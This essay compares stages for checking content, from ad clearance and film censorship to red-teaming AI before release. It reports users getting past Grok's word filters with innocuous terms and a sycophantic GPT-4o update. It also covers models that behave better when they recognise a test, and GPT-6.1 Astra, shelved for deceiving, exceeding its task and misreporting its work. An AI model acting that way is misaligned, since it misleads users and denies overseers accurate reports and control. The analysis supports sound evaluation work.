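Most public arguments about moderation are about whether a platform should have removed a particular post. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that this focus leads regulators to the wrong remedies. They picture a platform as something like a court, in which moderators apply written rules to one post after another, so they demand a review of each decision and more procedural rights for users, as a court would provide.

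Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argues that online speech is too fast and plentiful to moderate as a collection of individual judgments. In Douek's view, giving everyone an appeal produces "accountability theatre", because users can contest a decision about one post but nobody examines the choices that determine how millions of similar posts are treated. Douek wants lawmakers to regulate those choices, which platforms make before any case arises.

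The upstream choices for the councillor video include the score at which the classifier blocks a video, whether borderline videos stay public while they wait for review, and what the recommendation system promotes. Removing the video changes none of these. TikTok's 8.8 million reinstatements likewise correct individual mistakes, but they improve the system only if someone works out why it removed those videos.

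In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a 2023 reply to Douek, Klonick disputes both Douek's description of the field and Douek's conclusion. Klonick, whose work Douek had criticised, argues that no scholar held the simple court-like view. Douek's evidence that scholars did was a footnote citing eight works, and Klonick says researchers had described moderation as a complex, changing system for two decades. Klonick blames the media or lawmakers themselves for lawmakers' preoccupation with famous cases.

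Klonick's more important objection is that individual decisions are parts of the system, so no one can understand the system without understanding them. This objection would hold even if Douek had described the scholarship correctly. Klonick fears that treating the two approaches as alternatives could undo procedural protections that users' advocates fought hard for. Klonick also objects to the proposed enforcement, in which a new government agency would oversee the least visible parts of moderation and set standards for them.

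Klonick and Douek largely agree that upstream decisions matter, but disagree about whether attention to individual cases hinders work on them. Individual complaints often reveal faults in the system, which supports Klonick's view. But a platform can handle every complaint fairly and still have a badly set classifier, so Douek is right that good appeals are not evidence of good moderation. Griffin and Stallman's proposal to study samples of complaints and use them to correct the system would combine both approaches.

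### When there is too much to review

AI has left some operators little choice but to act before submissions reach moderators. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv said that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling the limit a stopgap.

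The cap reduces the load from people who submit many papers, regardless of the papers' quality, so it also affects a careful researcher who finishes three in a month. It doesn't stop someone from submitting a single paper full of invented references.

Submissions rose anyway, to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to tell whether they would have risen faster without the cap. A limit on each person also can't hold down the total if more people submit or if co-authors take turns.

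The music streaming service Deezer receives a larger volume of AI-generated content and applies its controls at a different stage. It accepts fully AI-generated tracks, labels them as AI-generated and keeps them out of its recommendations. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer said it receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Reviewing a day's tracks at three minutes each would take 4,500 hours, or more than 560 eight-hour shifts.

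Listeners can still find the tracks, and a musician whose work Deezer wrongly labels as AI-generated loses recommendations but keeps the song online. Deezer also doesn't have to decide whether each song is good or harmful. The policy depends on a detector that can recognise AI music, and it treats a sincere composer who uses AI the same as someone uploading thousands of tracks for money.

AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. The low share may not be a result of the recommendation policy, since listeners might have ignored most of the tracks anyway. The fraud shows the limits of controlling distribution through recommendations, because someone who uses software to play their own tracks for royalties doesn't need Deezer to recommend them.

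### Sexualised images made with Grok

Unlike arXiv and Deezer, X shared an owner with an AI generator. X Corp., which runs the platform, and xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, had been sister companies since March 2025, so they could have coordinated checks at every stage from the model to the published post. The most detailed public account of what happened instead is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports on an investigation under Canada's federal privacy law for businesses.

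Users could ask Grok for images by mentioning @Grok in a public conversation on X. The account replied there with the finished image, which was public by default. Because generating an image also published it, nobody, including the person pictured, could object before others saw it. In July 2025 xAI introduced a model that was better at preserving a person's face when editing a photograph. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people.

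Within days, users were turning ordinary photographs into sexualised images of real people, many of them women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Other estimates were lower, and the Commissioner did not endorse any of them. Three million images in 11 days is about 11,000 an hour. Even at 25 seconds an image, reviewing those alone would have required nearly 80 people working at any given time, day and night. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

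The companies had filters. xAI told the Commissioner that it screened requests and outputs with classifiers that looked for words such as "child", and compared files with databases of known abuse images. But a newly generated image has no match in these databases, and users avoided the word filters with innocuous terms such as "paint" and "floss".

Two earlier checks were missing or inadequate. One was the risk assessment. X Corp. had assessed the privacy effects of an older image model but did not extend the assessment to the new one until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not @Grok separately, reasoning that the account only offered another way to use existing features. The Commissioner disagreed, because @Grok showed its images to everyone in the conversation. xAI had foreseen that people might use Grok for sexual exploitation, but it rated the periodic generation of sexualised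 deepfakes a "low" risk and did not consider that large numbers of users might try it.

The companies also had no process for obtaining consent from the people pictured, and said that users bore primary responsibility for what they generated. X could tell when a user was editing a picture from someone else's account, so it could have required that account's permission before Grok edited a photograph of a person. This would have stopped many of the requests, though not all, because people also post photographs of others.

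X Corp. says it began its crisis response on 28 December. xAI introduced the main technical restrictions on 8 January, blocking @Grok from making sexualised images of identifiable people and limiting its image generation to paying subscribers. It extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. Charging for access reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify, but it doesn't make the images safer. The companies also searched for existing images to remove, and later improved their detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing.

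These measures seem to have helped. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, analysed more than 20,000 Grok images from the week to 1 January and found that over half contained people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share in its samples was close to 10%. These figures include images that may not be harmful, since some of the people shown will have been fictional or have consented. X Corp. said its actions had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but did not give the original total. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, October 2026), citing Reuters, reported that in tests Grok had still produced sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented. The article gave no date for the tests and did not name the testers.

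The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) concluded in June that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law, and that strong safeguards before launch could probably have prevented the harm at a comparable cost. The Commissioner, who cannot issue orders under the current law, recommended suspending the image generator until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and kept the generator running, but promised quarterly reports and independent audits. The Commissioner considered the complaint unresolved because the companies had not shown that the new safeguards worked.

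The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in X's three annual reports, one of which classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok whether it counts as part of the platform or as a related system. The European Commission is still investigating. Grok's omission supports Douek's case for examining upstream decisions, but also shows that an upstream review can fail if the company chooses what to leave out.

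Ofcom, the British regulator, is also still investigating X. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began on 12 January and covers whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected its users from it. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and related complaints, but had not yet issued a provisional decision. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

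Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). The UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, provides search or produces pornography (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). Ofcom can therefore investigate how X handled the images on its platform, but it cannot investigate xAI, the sister company that built the generator.

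## Scripts, sources and sign-off in creative and editorial work

Film, television and publishing had to decide at what stage to check content long before people could generate images on X. Television advertising is a useful case because a single ad is expensive to film and reaches a large audience at once. In Britain, an ad normally goes through one check before filming and another afterwards.

### How a British television ad gets on air

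Clearcast checks ads for British broadcasters against the country's broadcast advertising code. It clears tens of thousands a year, according to ASA's *Clearcast the clearance body for TV ads in the UK*. (The ASA, or Advertising Standards Authority, is the regulator that handles complaints about ads.)

Suppose the council that closed the swimming pool opens a new one, and its advertising agency wants to call it "the cheapest swim in the county". Under Clearcast's *Clearance Process*, the agency first uploads a script covering the voice-over, pictures and on-screen text, along with evidence for its claims, in this case a list of prices at the county's other pools. Within about three working days, Clearcast approves the script or lists the changes it wants. A script with advanced scientific claims may go to a consultant and take longer.

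The agency then films the ad. It can submit a rough cut, which is optional but recommended. Clearcast's staff watch the rough cut, decide whether to restrict when the ad can air, and check that any legal text is large enough and stays on screen long enough. At the last stage, software tests the finished file for faults such as poor sound or images that could trigger photosensitive epilepsy. A staff member then checks the ad against the rules a final time.

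The script stage is the natural time to check a claim about prices, because the agency has to submit its evidence with the script. Other problems appear only on film. If a script has a boy run to the water, reviewers need the footage to see whether he sprints across wet tiles. A correctly worded disclaimer can be on screen too briefly to read, and an editor can create a dangerous flicker by cutting quickly between two harmless shots.

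Some ads can't follow a script, such as when a presenter interviews strangers by a pool. Clearcast will send someone to advise during filming, but its *On-Set Guidance* states that this advice is not clearance. The final check then has to cover whatever the script did not specify.

Deleting "cheapest" from a script takes a minute, but removing it after filming may mean bringing back the actor and crew. If that costs £30,000 and one script in 20 contains a claim that Clearcast would reject, checking scripts first saves an average of £1,500 per ad. Menzies and colleagues found no general rule that software faults cost more to fix later, but an ad does cost more to fix after filming if it needs a reshoot. RTÉ (2026), the Irish broadcaster, tells advertisers not to start production until they have written approval of the script.

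### Hollywood's censors and the Production Code

In the 1930s, Hollywood added early checks on films to the existing late ones. For two decades, censor boards in several American states and many cities had watched finished films and ordered cuts before cinemas could show them. The boards disagreed, so a studio might need one version for Ohio and another for New York. A cut could also make the plot incoherent, and by then the studio had paid for the whole film.

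The studios adopted a set of moral rules, the Production Code, in 1930. They enforced it loosely until 1934, when they set up an office under Joseph Breen to apply it. Breen's staff read scripts and negotiated changes before filming, then watched the finished film before giving it a certificate. A member studio that released a film without one faced a $25,000 fine.

Breen's office still needed to check finished films after reading their scripts. It had read the script of *The Outlaw*, a western produced by Howard Hughes, but its most famous objection came when Breen saw the film in 1941 and complained about how it showed Jane Russell's breasts. He could not have known from the script how the camera would frame her.

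Critics of early control object that it suppresses legitimate work before anyone can see what was lost. In 1933, New York's censors rejected *Baby Face*, a film about a woman who sleeps her way to the top of a bank, and Warner Bros. altered it. An archivist found the original version in 2004, so people can now watch both and decide whether the censors were right. No such comparison is possible for MGM's planned film of *It Can't Happen Here*, Sinclair Lewis's novel about fascism in America, because the studio dropped the project in 1936 before making the film, after Breen warned it about the script. Lewis blamed the censors for the decision, though the studio said the reason was cost.

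The false alarm rate of an early check is very hard to measure. Someone can watch a sample of blocked films and count the acceptable ones, but they can only guess what film a blocked script would have become. Writers also learn what reviewers reject and stop proposing it, and those ideas leave no record.

Late review can have the same effect. A producer who expects a board to ban the finished film may never start it, and has more money at risk than a writer whose script comes back with notes. An early refusal at least leaves time to rewrite. The objection is strongest when the rules concern taste or politics and one office controls nearly every route to an audience, as Breen's did. It is much weaker against a request for a list of pool prices, because the line stays in if the prices support the claim. A publisher that blocks ideas early could also keep the refused plans with the reasons,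 and ask an outsider to review a sample.

### What changes when nobody has to film anything

If the agency generates the pool ad with AI, it can replace a rejected line for perhaps £20. If one script in 20 is rejected, checking scripts first now saves an average of £1 per ad instead of £1,500. On cost alone, the agency could just submit finished ads, as Trippi's factory model would suggest.

Somebody still has to collect the price list, though. When filming was expensive, the agency had a reason to gather its evidence early, because it wanted to avoid a reshoot. With AI, it may have a polished ad in an afternoon, before anyone has called the other pools for their prices.

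A script also covers less of an AI-generated film than of one shot with a camera. A film crew chooses or at least sees most of what is in front of the camera, but a generator fills in details that nobody specified, such as a rival company's logo on a towel or a pool without a lifeguard. Those details make checking the finished film more important, just as the number of films to check grows. An agency could make 5,000 versions of a 30-second ad, each for a different neighbourhood. Clearcast could check their shared claim once, but watching every version would take about 42 hours. The agency could avoid most of that viewing by having one film cleared and changing only the name of the neighbourhood.

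A reporter's rough draft often has visible gaps, such as a missing name or a note to check a figure. A language model tends to fill such gaps with something plausible, so its draft reads as finished before anyone has checked the facts. Editors could once treat clean prose as weak evidence that someone had worked carefully on a piece, but it is now much weaker evidence.

### Netflix's rules for productions

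Studios already use generative AI widely. *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026) reports that most of this use was in post-production, the editing and effects work done after filming and long after any script check. *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the 17 minutes also cost half as much, at a company that may spend $20 billion on content this year.

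Netflix has published guidance for its production partners, and TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes it at length. The table lists the main rules by the stage they apply to.

| Stage | What Netflix asks of a production |
|---|---|
| Planning | Tell Netflix about any intended use of generative AI, and get written approval before generating main characters, key visual elements or fictional settings central to the story |
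| Choosing tools | Use tools that do not store production data or train on it |
| Inputs | Do not enter unreleased scripts, images or personal data without explicit approval, or train a model on an artist's work without legal clearance |
| Performances | Get documented consent before making a digital version of a real performer, and take care with edits that change the emotion of a performance |
| Generated material | Do not substantially recreate copyrighted work, or present invented events or statements as real |

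Most of these rules apply before anyone generates anything, which makes sense for consent and confidentiality. If a designer pastes an unreleased script into a public chatbot, cutting the resulting scene won't undo the disclosure. The rule against recreating copyrighted work also needs a check on the result, because a prompt that mentions no existing film can still produce a character that looks like one from an existing film.

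The boundary between low and high risk is less clear. Cartoon Brew reports that background elements such as signs and incidental posters may need little oversight, but that adding AI-generated material to the final deliverables always needs written approval. A poster on a wall in the finished episode seems to fit both descriptions. According to TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators*, Netflix wants productions to flag early any AI-generated material that will appear on screen, even in the background. This lets Netflix settle doubtful cases while they are still easy to change.

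The system depends on people declaring their use of AI. The same rules cover outside vendors, but if an effects company generates a crowd and doesn't mention it, the shot may look like any other. Netflix could require vendors to deliver their project files and prompt records with the finished shot, so that a reviewer could compare them with the declaration.

### Twenty-six quotations in *The Future of Truth*

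Book publishers also review manuscripts in several stages, but those stages may do little to check sources. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, about AI's effect on truth, came out in May 2026. Five days later, a New York Times reporter called to ask whether there was a citation for a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military research agency. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that 26 quotations in the book did not hold up. The manuscript had been through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

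The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* describes several kinds of quotation error in the book. The technology journalist Kara Swisher said she had never said the words attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said two quotations credited to one of her books were not in it. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the words quoted, but in a radio interview rather than in the work cited.

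The hardest case was a quotation attributed to the philosopher Lee McIntyre, which began with his real words and ended with words he did not recognise. McIntyre said the ideas in the quotations the newspaper had flagged were consistent with his work, so an expert on McIntyre could have read the passage carefully and approved it. Finding the error would have required comparing the quotation with the original word for word.

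Rosenbaum's editors caught some AI errors. Early on, the tools produced dead links, false reference numbers and unsourced quotations, which were easy to spot. He says some errors that read smoothly remained in the text. The number of tracked changes shows how much the editors altered the text but is weak evidence of how many sources they opened.

Publishers have never done much fact-checking. The Scholarly Kitchen's *There Is No Truth There Is Only Workflow* (2020) describes an article by the writer Emma Eisenberg, who found that publishers did little of it and left authors legally responsible for accuracy. Eisenberg paid $4,000 to have a 110,000-word manuscript checked. Rosenbaum's book has more than 400 citations, which would take about 67 hours to check at ten minutes each.

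The best time for that check depends on how the false quotations got in, and accounts differ on this. According to AI Directory's summary of Rosenbaum's interview with Ars Technica, he marked the notes that came from AI and sent them to a fact-checker and copy editors, but some errors remained. If the tools invented quotations during research, the best time to catch them was when Rosenbaum added each one to the notes, before he had built an argument on it.

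In his own essay, however, Rosenbaum says that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, the tool could have changed a quotation after a fact-checker had approved it, and only a later check could have found the error. A writer can guard against both problems by saving a copy of the original passage with each quotation and running a program that compares the two after the last edit.

Authors may not control the last edit. The A.V. Club's *How AI tools are souring relationships between publishers and authors* summarises a Wired feature in which bestselling authors complained anonymously that large publishers were forcing AI tools into the workflow, and that this had led to invented quotations. If they are right, an author who checked everything before handing in the manuscript would have to check it all again at the proof stage.

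### Three kinds of newsroom failure

Journalists have made similar mistakes on shorter deadlines. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of them in *AI in journalism*, for the trade publication Press Gazette. In one, The New York Times published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation, which was false even if the summary was fair.

The newspaper could have prevented this when the reporter collected the material, by keeping AI summaries in a separate file from transcripts and allowing quotations only from the transcripts. An editor could also have caught it at approval by asking for the recording. An editor who only asked whether the quotation sounded like Poilievre would probably have let it through, since an accurate summary of his views would sound like him.

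The Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news outlet, published an AI-written column credited to an author who did not exist. The outlet said it noticed nothing suspicious until the supposed journalist sent an invoice in a different name. Wired had caught a purported freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way the year before.

The invoice worked as an identity check, but it came too late to stop publication. If the outlet had asked for payment details when it commissioned the piece, the same mismatch would have appeared before the column ran. A determined impostor could still supply matching details, so a video call would also be useful.

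Two Australian cases involved real writers. Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing, against the site's strict policy. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an article by an academic who admitted using AI to write it. Tobitt's account of these cases concerns how the writers worked. An article can break a rule about AI use even if every sentence in it is true, and an editor who has only the finished text cannot reliably detect the breach.

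An editor could ask contributors to declare their use of AI when they accept a commission, and to submit their notes and earlier drafts. Even an honest declaration can cover only the AI use the writer knows about. Hachette pulled a forthcoming horror novel in March 2026 after people online accused its author of using AI. Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) reports that the author denied using it and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book.

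### The Washington Post's podcasts

In most of these cases the publisher did not know about the fault, but The Washington Post released its AI product despite having test results showing that it often failed.

On 10 December 2025 the newspaper launched Your Personal Podcast, which uses AI to turn its reporting into an audio programme for each listener. Tani (2025) obtained the results of the internal tests and reported them in *'Iterate through'*. In three rounds, staff marked between 68% and 84% of scripts as unpublishable. The company's reviewers concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much and could add risk. The product team still recommended releasing the tool with a label saying it was a work in progress and could make mistakes.

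The testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, so the failure rate overstates the share of scripts with serious errors. If only a quarter of the failures in the best round were serious, 17% of scripts would have had serious errors. At that rate, someone who listened every weekday would hear at least one seriously faulty podcast in 61% of weeks, assuming that the errors were independent and the product had not improved before launch.

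Within 48 hours of the launch, staff had reported invented and misattributed quotations, and commentary that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own, according to Semafor's *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. The Post defended the launch as normal product development and said the podcasts were in beta. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reported that the Post planned to continue.

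The tests found the same kind of problems that listeners later heard, but the Post had no rule that a failed test would stop the release. It could have set a maximum failure rate before testing began, when nobody yet knew what result would be convenient.

A personalised podcast also removes the usual last check, because no editor could listen to a separate programme for every subscriber. According to NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025), the app instead tells listeners to "verify information" against the source material. That leaves the editor's work to listeners, who know the least about the reporting and may be in a car, where checking is difficult.

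The newspaper could have personalised the podcasts after editorial approval. An editor would approve one short audio version of each of the day's 50 main stories, and the software would then choose which to play and in what order. The editor's work would stay the same however many people listened. Subscribers would lose some options, such as stories written for their level of knowledge, but would hear only words an editor had approved.

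### Games that generate content during play

The Post could at least have run an automatic check on each complete script before anyone heard it. A video game that generates dialogue during play has no complete script to check, because the next line depends on what the player says.

Valve runs the online game shop Steam, and its *Content Survey* distinguishes pre-generated content, which developers make with AI before release, from live-generated content, which AI makes while the game is running. Valve's reviewers examine pre-generated art, sound and text as they do work made without AI. For live-generated content, the developer must also describe the guardrails that keep the AI from producing anything illegal.

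VGC's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules* cites an analysis that found nearly 8,000 games released in the first half of 2025 whose developers disclosed using generative AI, compared with about 1,000 in all of 2024. The count relies on developers to report their own use, so the true number is probably higher. The count also includes games whose only AI-generated content is a picture, which Valve can review before release.

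Suppose a game has a shopkeeper who will talk about anything, and testers hold 1,000 conversations with the shopkeeper before release. If none goes wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000, which still allows as many as 3,000 bad conversations in the first million. The calculation assumes that players behave like the testers, but some players will spend hours trying to make the shopkeeper say something terrible.

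Valve asks developers to describe their guardrails, but a description is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate. Its survey also covers games that connect to an outside AI service. If the service's provider updates its model, an AI-driven shopkeeper in the game may start to behave differently even though the game files Valve approved haven't changed. The developer would have to repeat its tests after each update to know whether the guardrails still worked.

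Players can also flag harmful content once the game is on sale. Outlook Respawn's *Valve Clarifies Steam AI Policy* says that developers of games with live-generated content must support a feature that lets players report offensive material immediately. The player who reports the material has already seen it, but the report can protect others if the developer uses it to improve the guardrails.

A developer who wants every line approved can generate 2,000 of them in advance, have someone read them all, and let the game choose among them. A shopkeeper in the game could then discuss only what the writers had thought of. Valve requires a similar approach for adults-only sexual content. It does not accept games that generate this content during play, because it considers the legal and customer risks too great, but developers can make it beforehand and submit it for review.

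## Red-teaming during development and before release

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its faults. For example, testers might spend a day trying to make a game's AI shopkeeper say something terrible. The name comes from American war games of the Cold War, in which some officers played the Soviet enemy. A developer can red-team a system while building it, or test the finished system and use the result to decide whether to release it.

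### The cycle

A red-teaming exercise usually goes through six steps:

choose harms → recruit testers → run trials → grade the results → fix the faults → retest

Suppose the news site is building a chatbot that answers residents' questions about the council. The team first decides which harms to look for. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on Microsoft's experience and recommends starting with the damage a failure could do, then working backwards to how it might happen. The same language model could help someone write stories or summarise patients' records, and a mistake in the records could do far more damage. For the chatbot, the team might look for invented statements attributed to councillors and bad advice to residents in distress.

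The team then recruits testers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) studied six exercises and found that developers used experts, crowds of paid workers or volunteers, and other language models. Testing lasted six or seven months in two of them. Crowd testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce.

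Some testers should behave like ordinary users. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone works hard to get it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. Testers also need to repeat their requests, because a model can answer the same question differently. To look for gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's team wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

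Software can grade simple cases, such as whether an answer contains hate speech. Microsoft found software less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where its team turned to experts. Somebody would have to check the statements the chatbot attributes to councillors against the minutes.

Microsoft's red team identifies problems and leaves the fixes to the product teams. The news site could train its model further, or allow the chatbot to quote councillors only from the minutes. The testers then repeat the requests that the chatbot handled badly and try new ones, to check that the fix works beyond the original examples. They should include acceptable requests too, in case the chatbot now refuses to discuss councillors at all. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of testing and fixing, and warns that a fix can introduce new risks.

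### Testing during development and at the gate

If the team discovers the invented statements early, it can change the training data or redesign the product. If it finds them a week before launch, it can realistically only delay the chatbot, restrict it to questions about opening hours, or add a filter. A filter may stop the failures that testers found while leaving the model as likely to make things up as before.

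Testing at the release gate examines the system that readers will use. Developers keep changing a system after early tests, so those results may no longer hold at launch. A release gate also gives someone the power to stop a product whose faults the developer has not managed to fix.

A developer may need to check a model even before its own staff use it. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Checking this early makes sense for agents, which can do damage inside a company long before any customer has access.

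OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks that summer, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During the pause it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Although the pause was not prompted by a red-team finding, it led to changes in how OpenAI trained later versions, and a release gate comes too late to make such changes.

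### What a clean result proves

The limit on the failure rate of the game's shopkeeper came from a short calculation that works for any number of trials. Suppose testers run n independent trials of the chatbot and see no failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

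| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be zero, but the team can't rule out 1,000 failures in a million uses. If the chatbot fails once in 10,000 answers, 3,000 trials have a 74% chance of missing the problem.

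The trials also have to be independent. If the testers write 100 questions and reword each one 30 times, they have 3,000 results. But if the chatbot handles every version of a question the same way, they have learned only as much as from 100 trials, and the upper bound is about 3%.

Suppose testers find five failures in 3,000 questions, the developer trains the chatbot on those failures, and the testers repeat the same questions. A clean second result shows that the chatbot has learned those answers, but the 0.1% bound on the failure rate applies only if the testers use new questions.

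### What finite tests miss

The calculation is also valid only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1% of residents' questions are about legal disputes with the council, which no tester thought to try, and the chatbot answers 5% of those questions harmfully. That produces 500 harmful answers per million questions, and more trials of the same kind would reveal none of them.

Attackers are even harder to plan for, because they look for weaknesses and repeat whatever works. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They conclude that developers can't make a model impossible to break, and should aim to make breaking it take more resources than it is worth.

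Long conversations give a system more chances to fail. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 5% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. The risk per reply may also rise as the conversation goes on, for instance if the chatbot gradually adopts a resident's angry tone. Testing 3,000 conversations of that length requires grading 150,000 replies. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to get around its safeguards better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of steps.

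Later changes to the chatbot, such as an added memory, a new source or different instructions, can make a test result out of date. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists further safety documents for updated models, including one for a GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October 2026.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose it recognises 2,700 of 3,000 trials as tests. Only the other 300 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. Testers would not know that the bound had risen, because they can't easily tell which trials the model recognised. They can make tests harder to recognise by using realistic requests and files, and can compare the results with a sample of conversations after release.

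### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company's checks failed.

OpenAI had run automated tests, asked experts to try the model, checked its safety and given it to a small number of users. The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop launches. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

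The automated results were generally good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial used the same kind of ratings to judge the finished model. People who enjoy flattery will rate it highly in both cases, so the trial was probably bad at detecting the sycophancy that the training encouraged, and adding more users would not have fixed this.

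Earlier tests of the separate changes had not revealed the problem either. Each change had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination caused the problem. Testers could notice it only by examining the combined model, and the experts who did so came closest to noticing it.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect a very large number of them.

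OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the metrics looked good and the concerns were based on testers' impressions.

Keeping the last promise could cause many false alarms, since a tester may feel uneasy about almost any change in tone. A developer could respond to that unease by running a specific test. In this case, testers could have run 200 conversations in which a user proposes a bad idea and compared how often the old and new models encouraged it. That would probably have taken less time than the rollback.

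### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The company had planned to release the model in October, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes expectations of a major improvement, especially in work without human help.

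OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done. These faults are worse together because a user who relies on an agent's own report may never learn that it exceeded its instructions.

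The decision was consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a release, though the promise may not have caused it. It was also easier in one respect, since the test results in 2026 were bad. In 2025, managers would have had to overrule good results because a few experts felt uneasy.

When nobody knows what level of deception is acceptable, a developer can use the previous model as a standard. But if each model only has to match the previous one, a fault in the first can persist indefinitely. The public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can check whether the decision about it was a false alarm, as with the film scripts that censors blocked.

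Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. A developer that loses money by delaying has a reason to set lenient thresholds or reinterpret a bad result. Developers could partly address this by publishing their thresholds before testing and letting an outside body confirm the results.

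### Reassurance without protection

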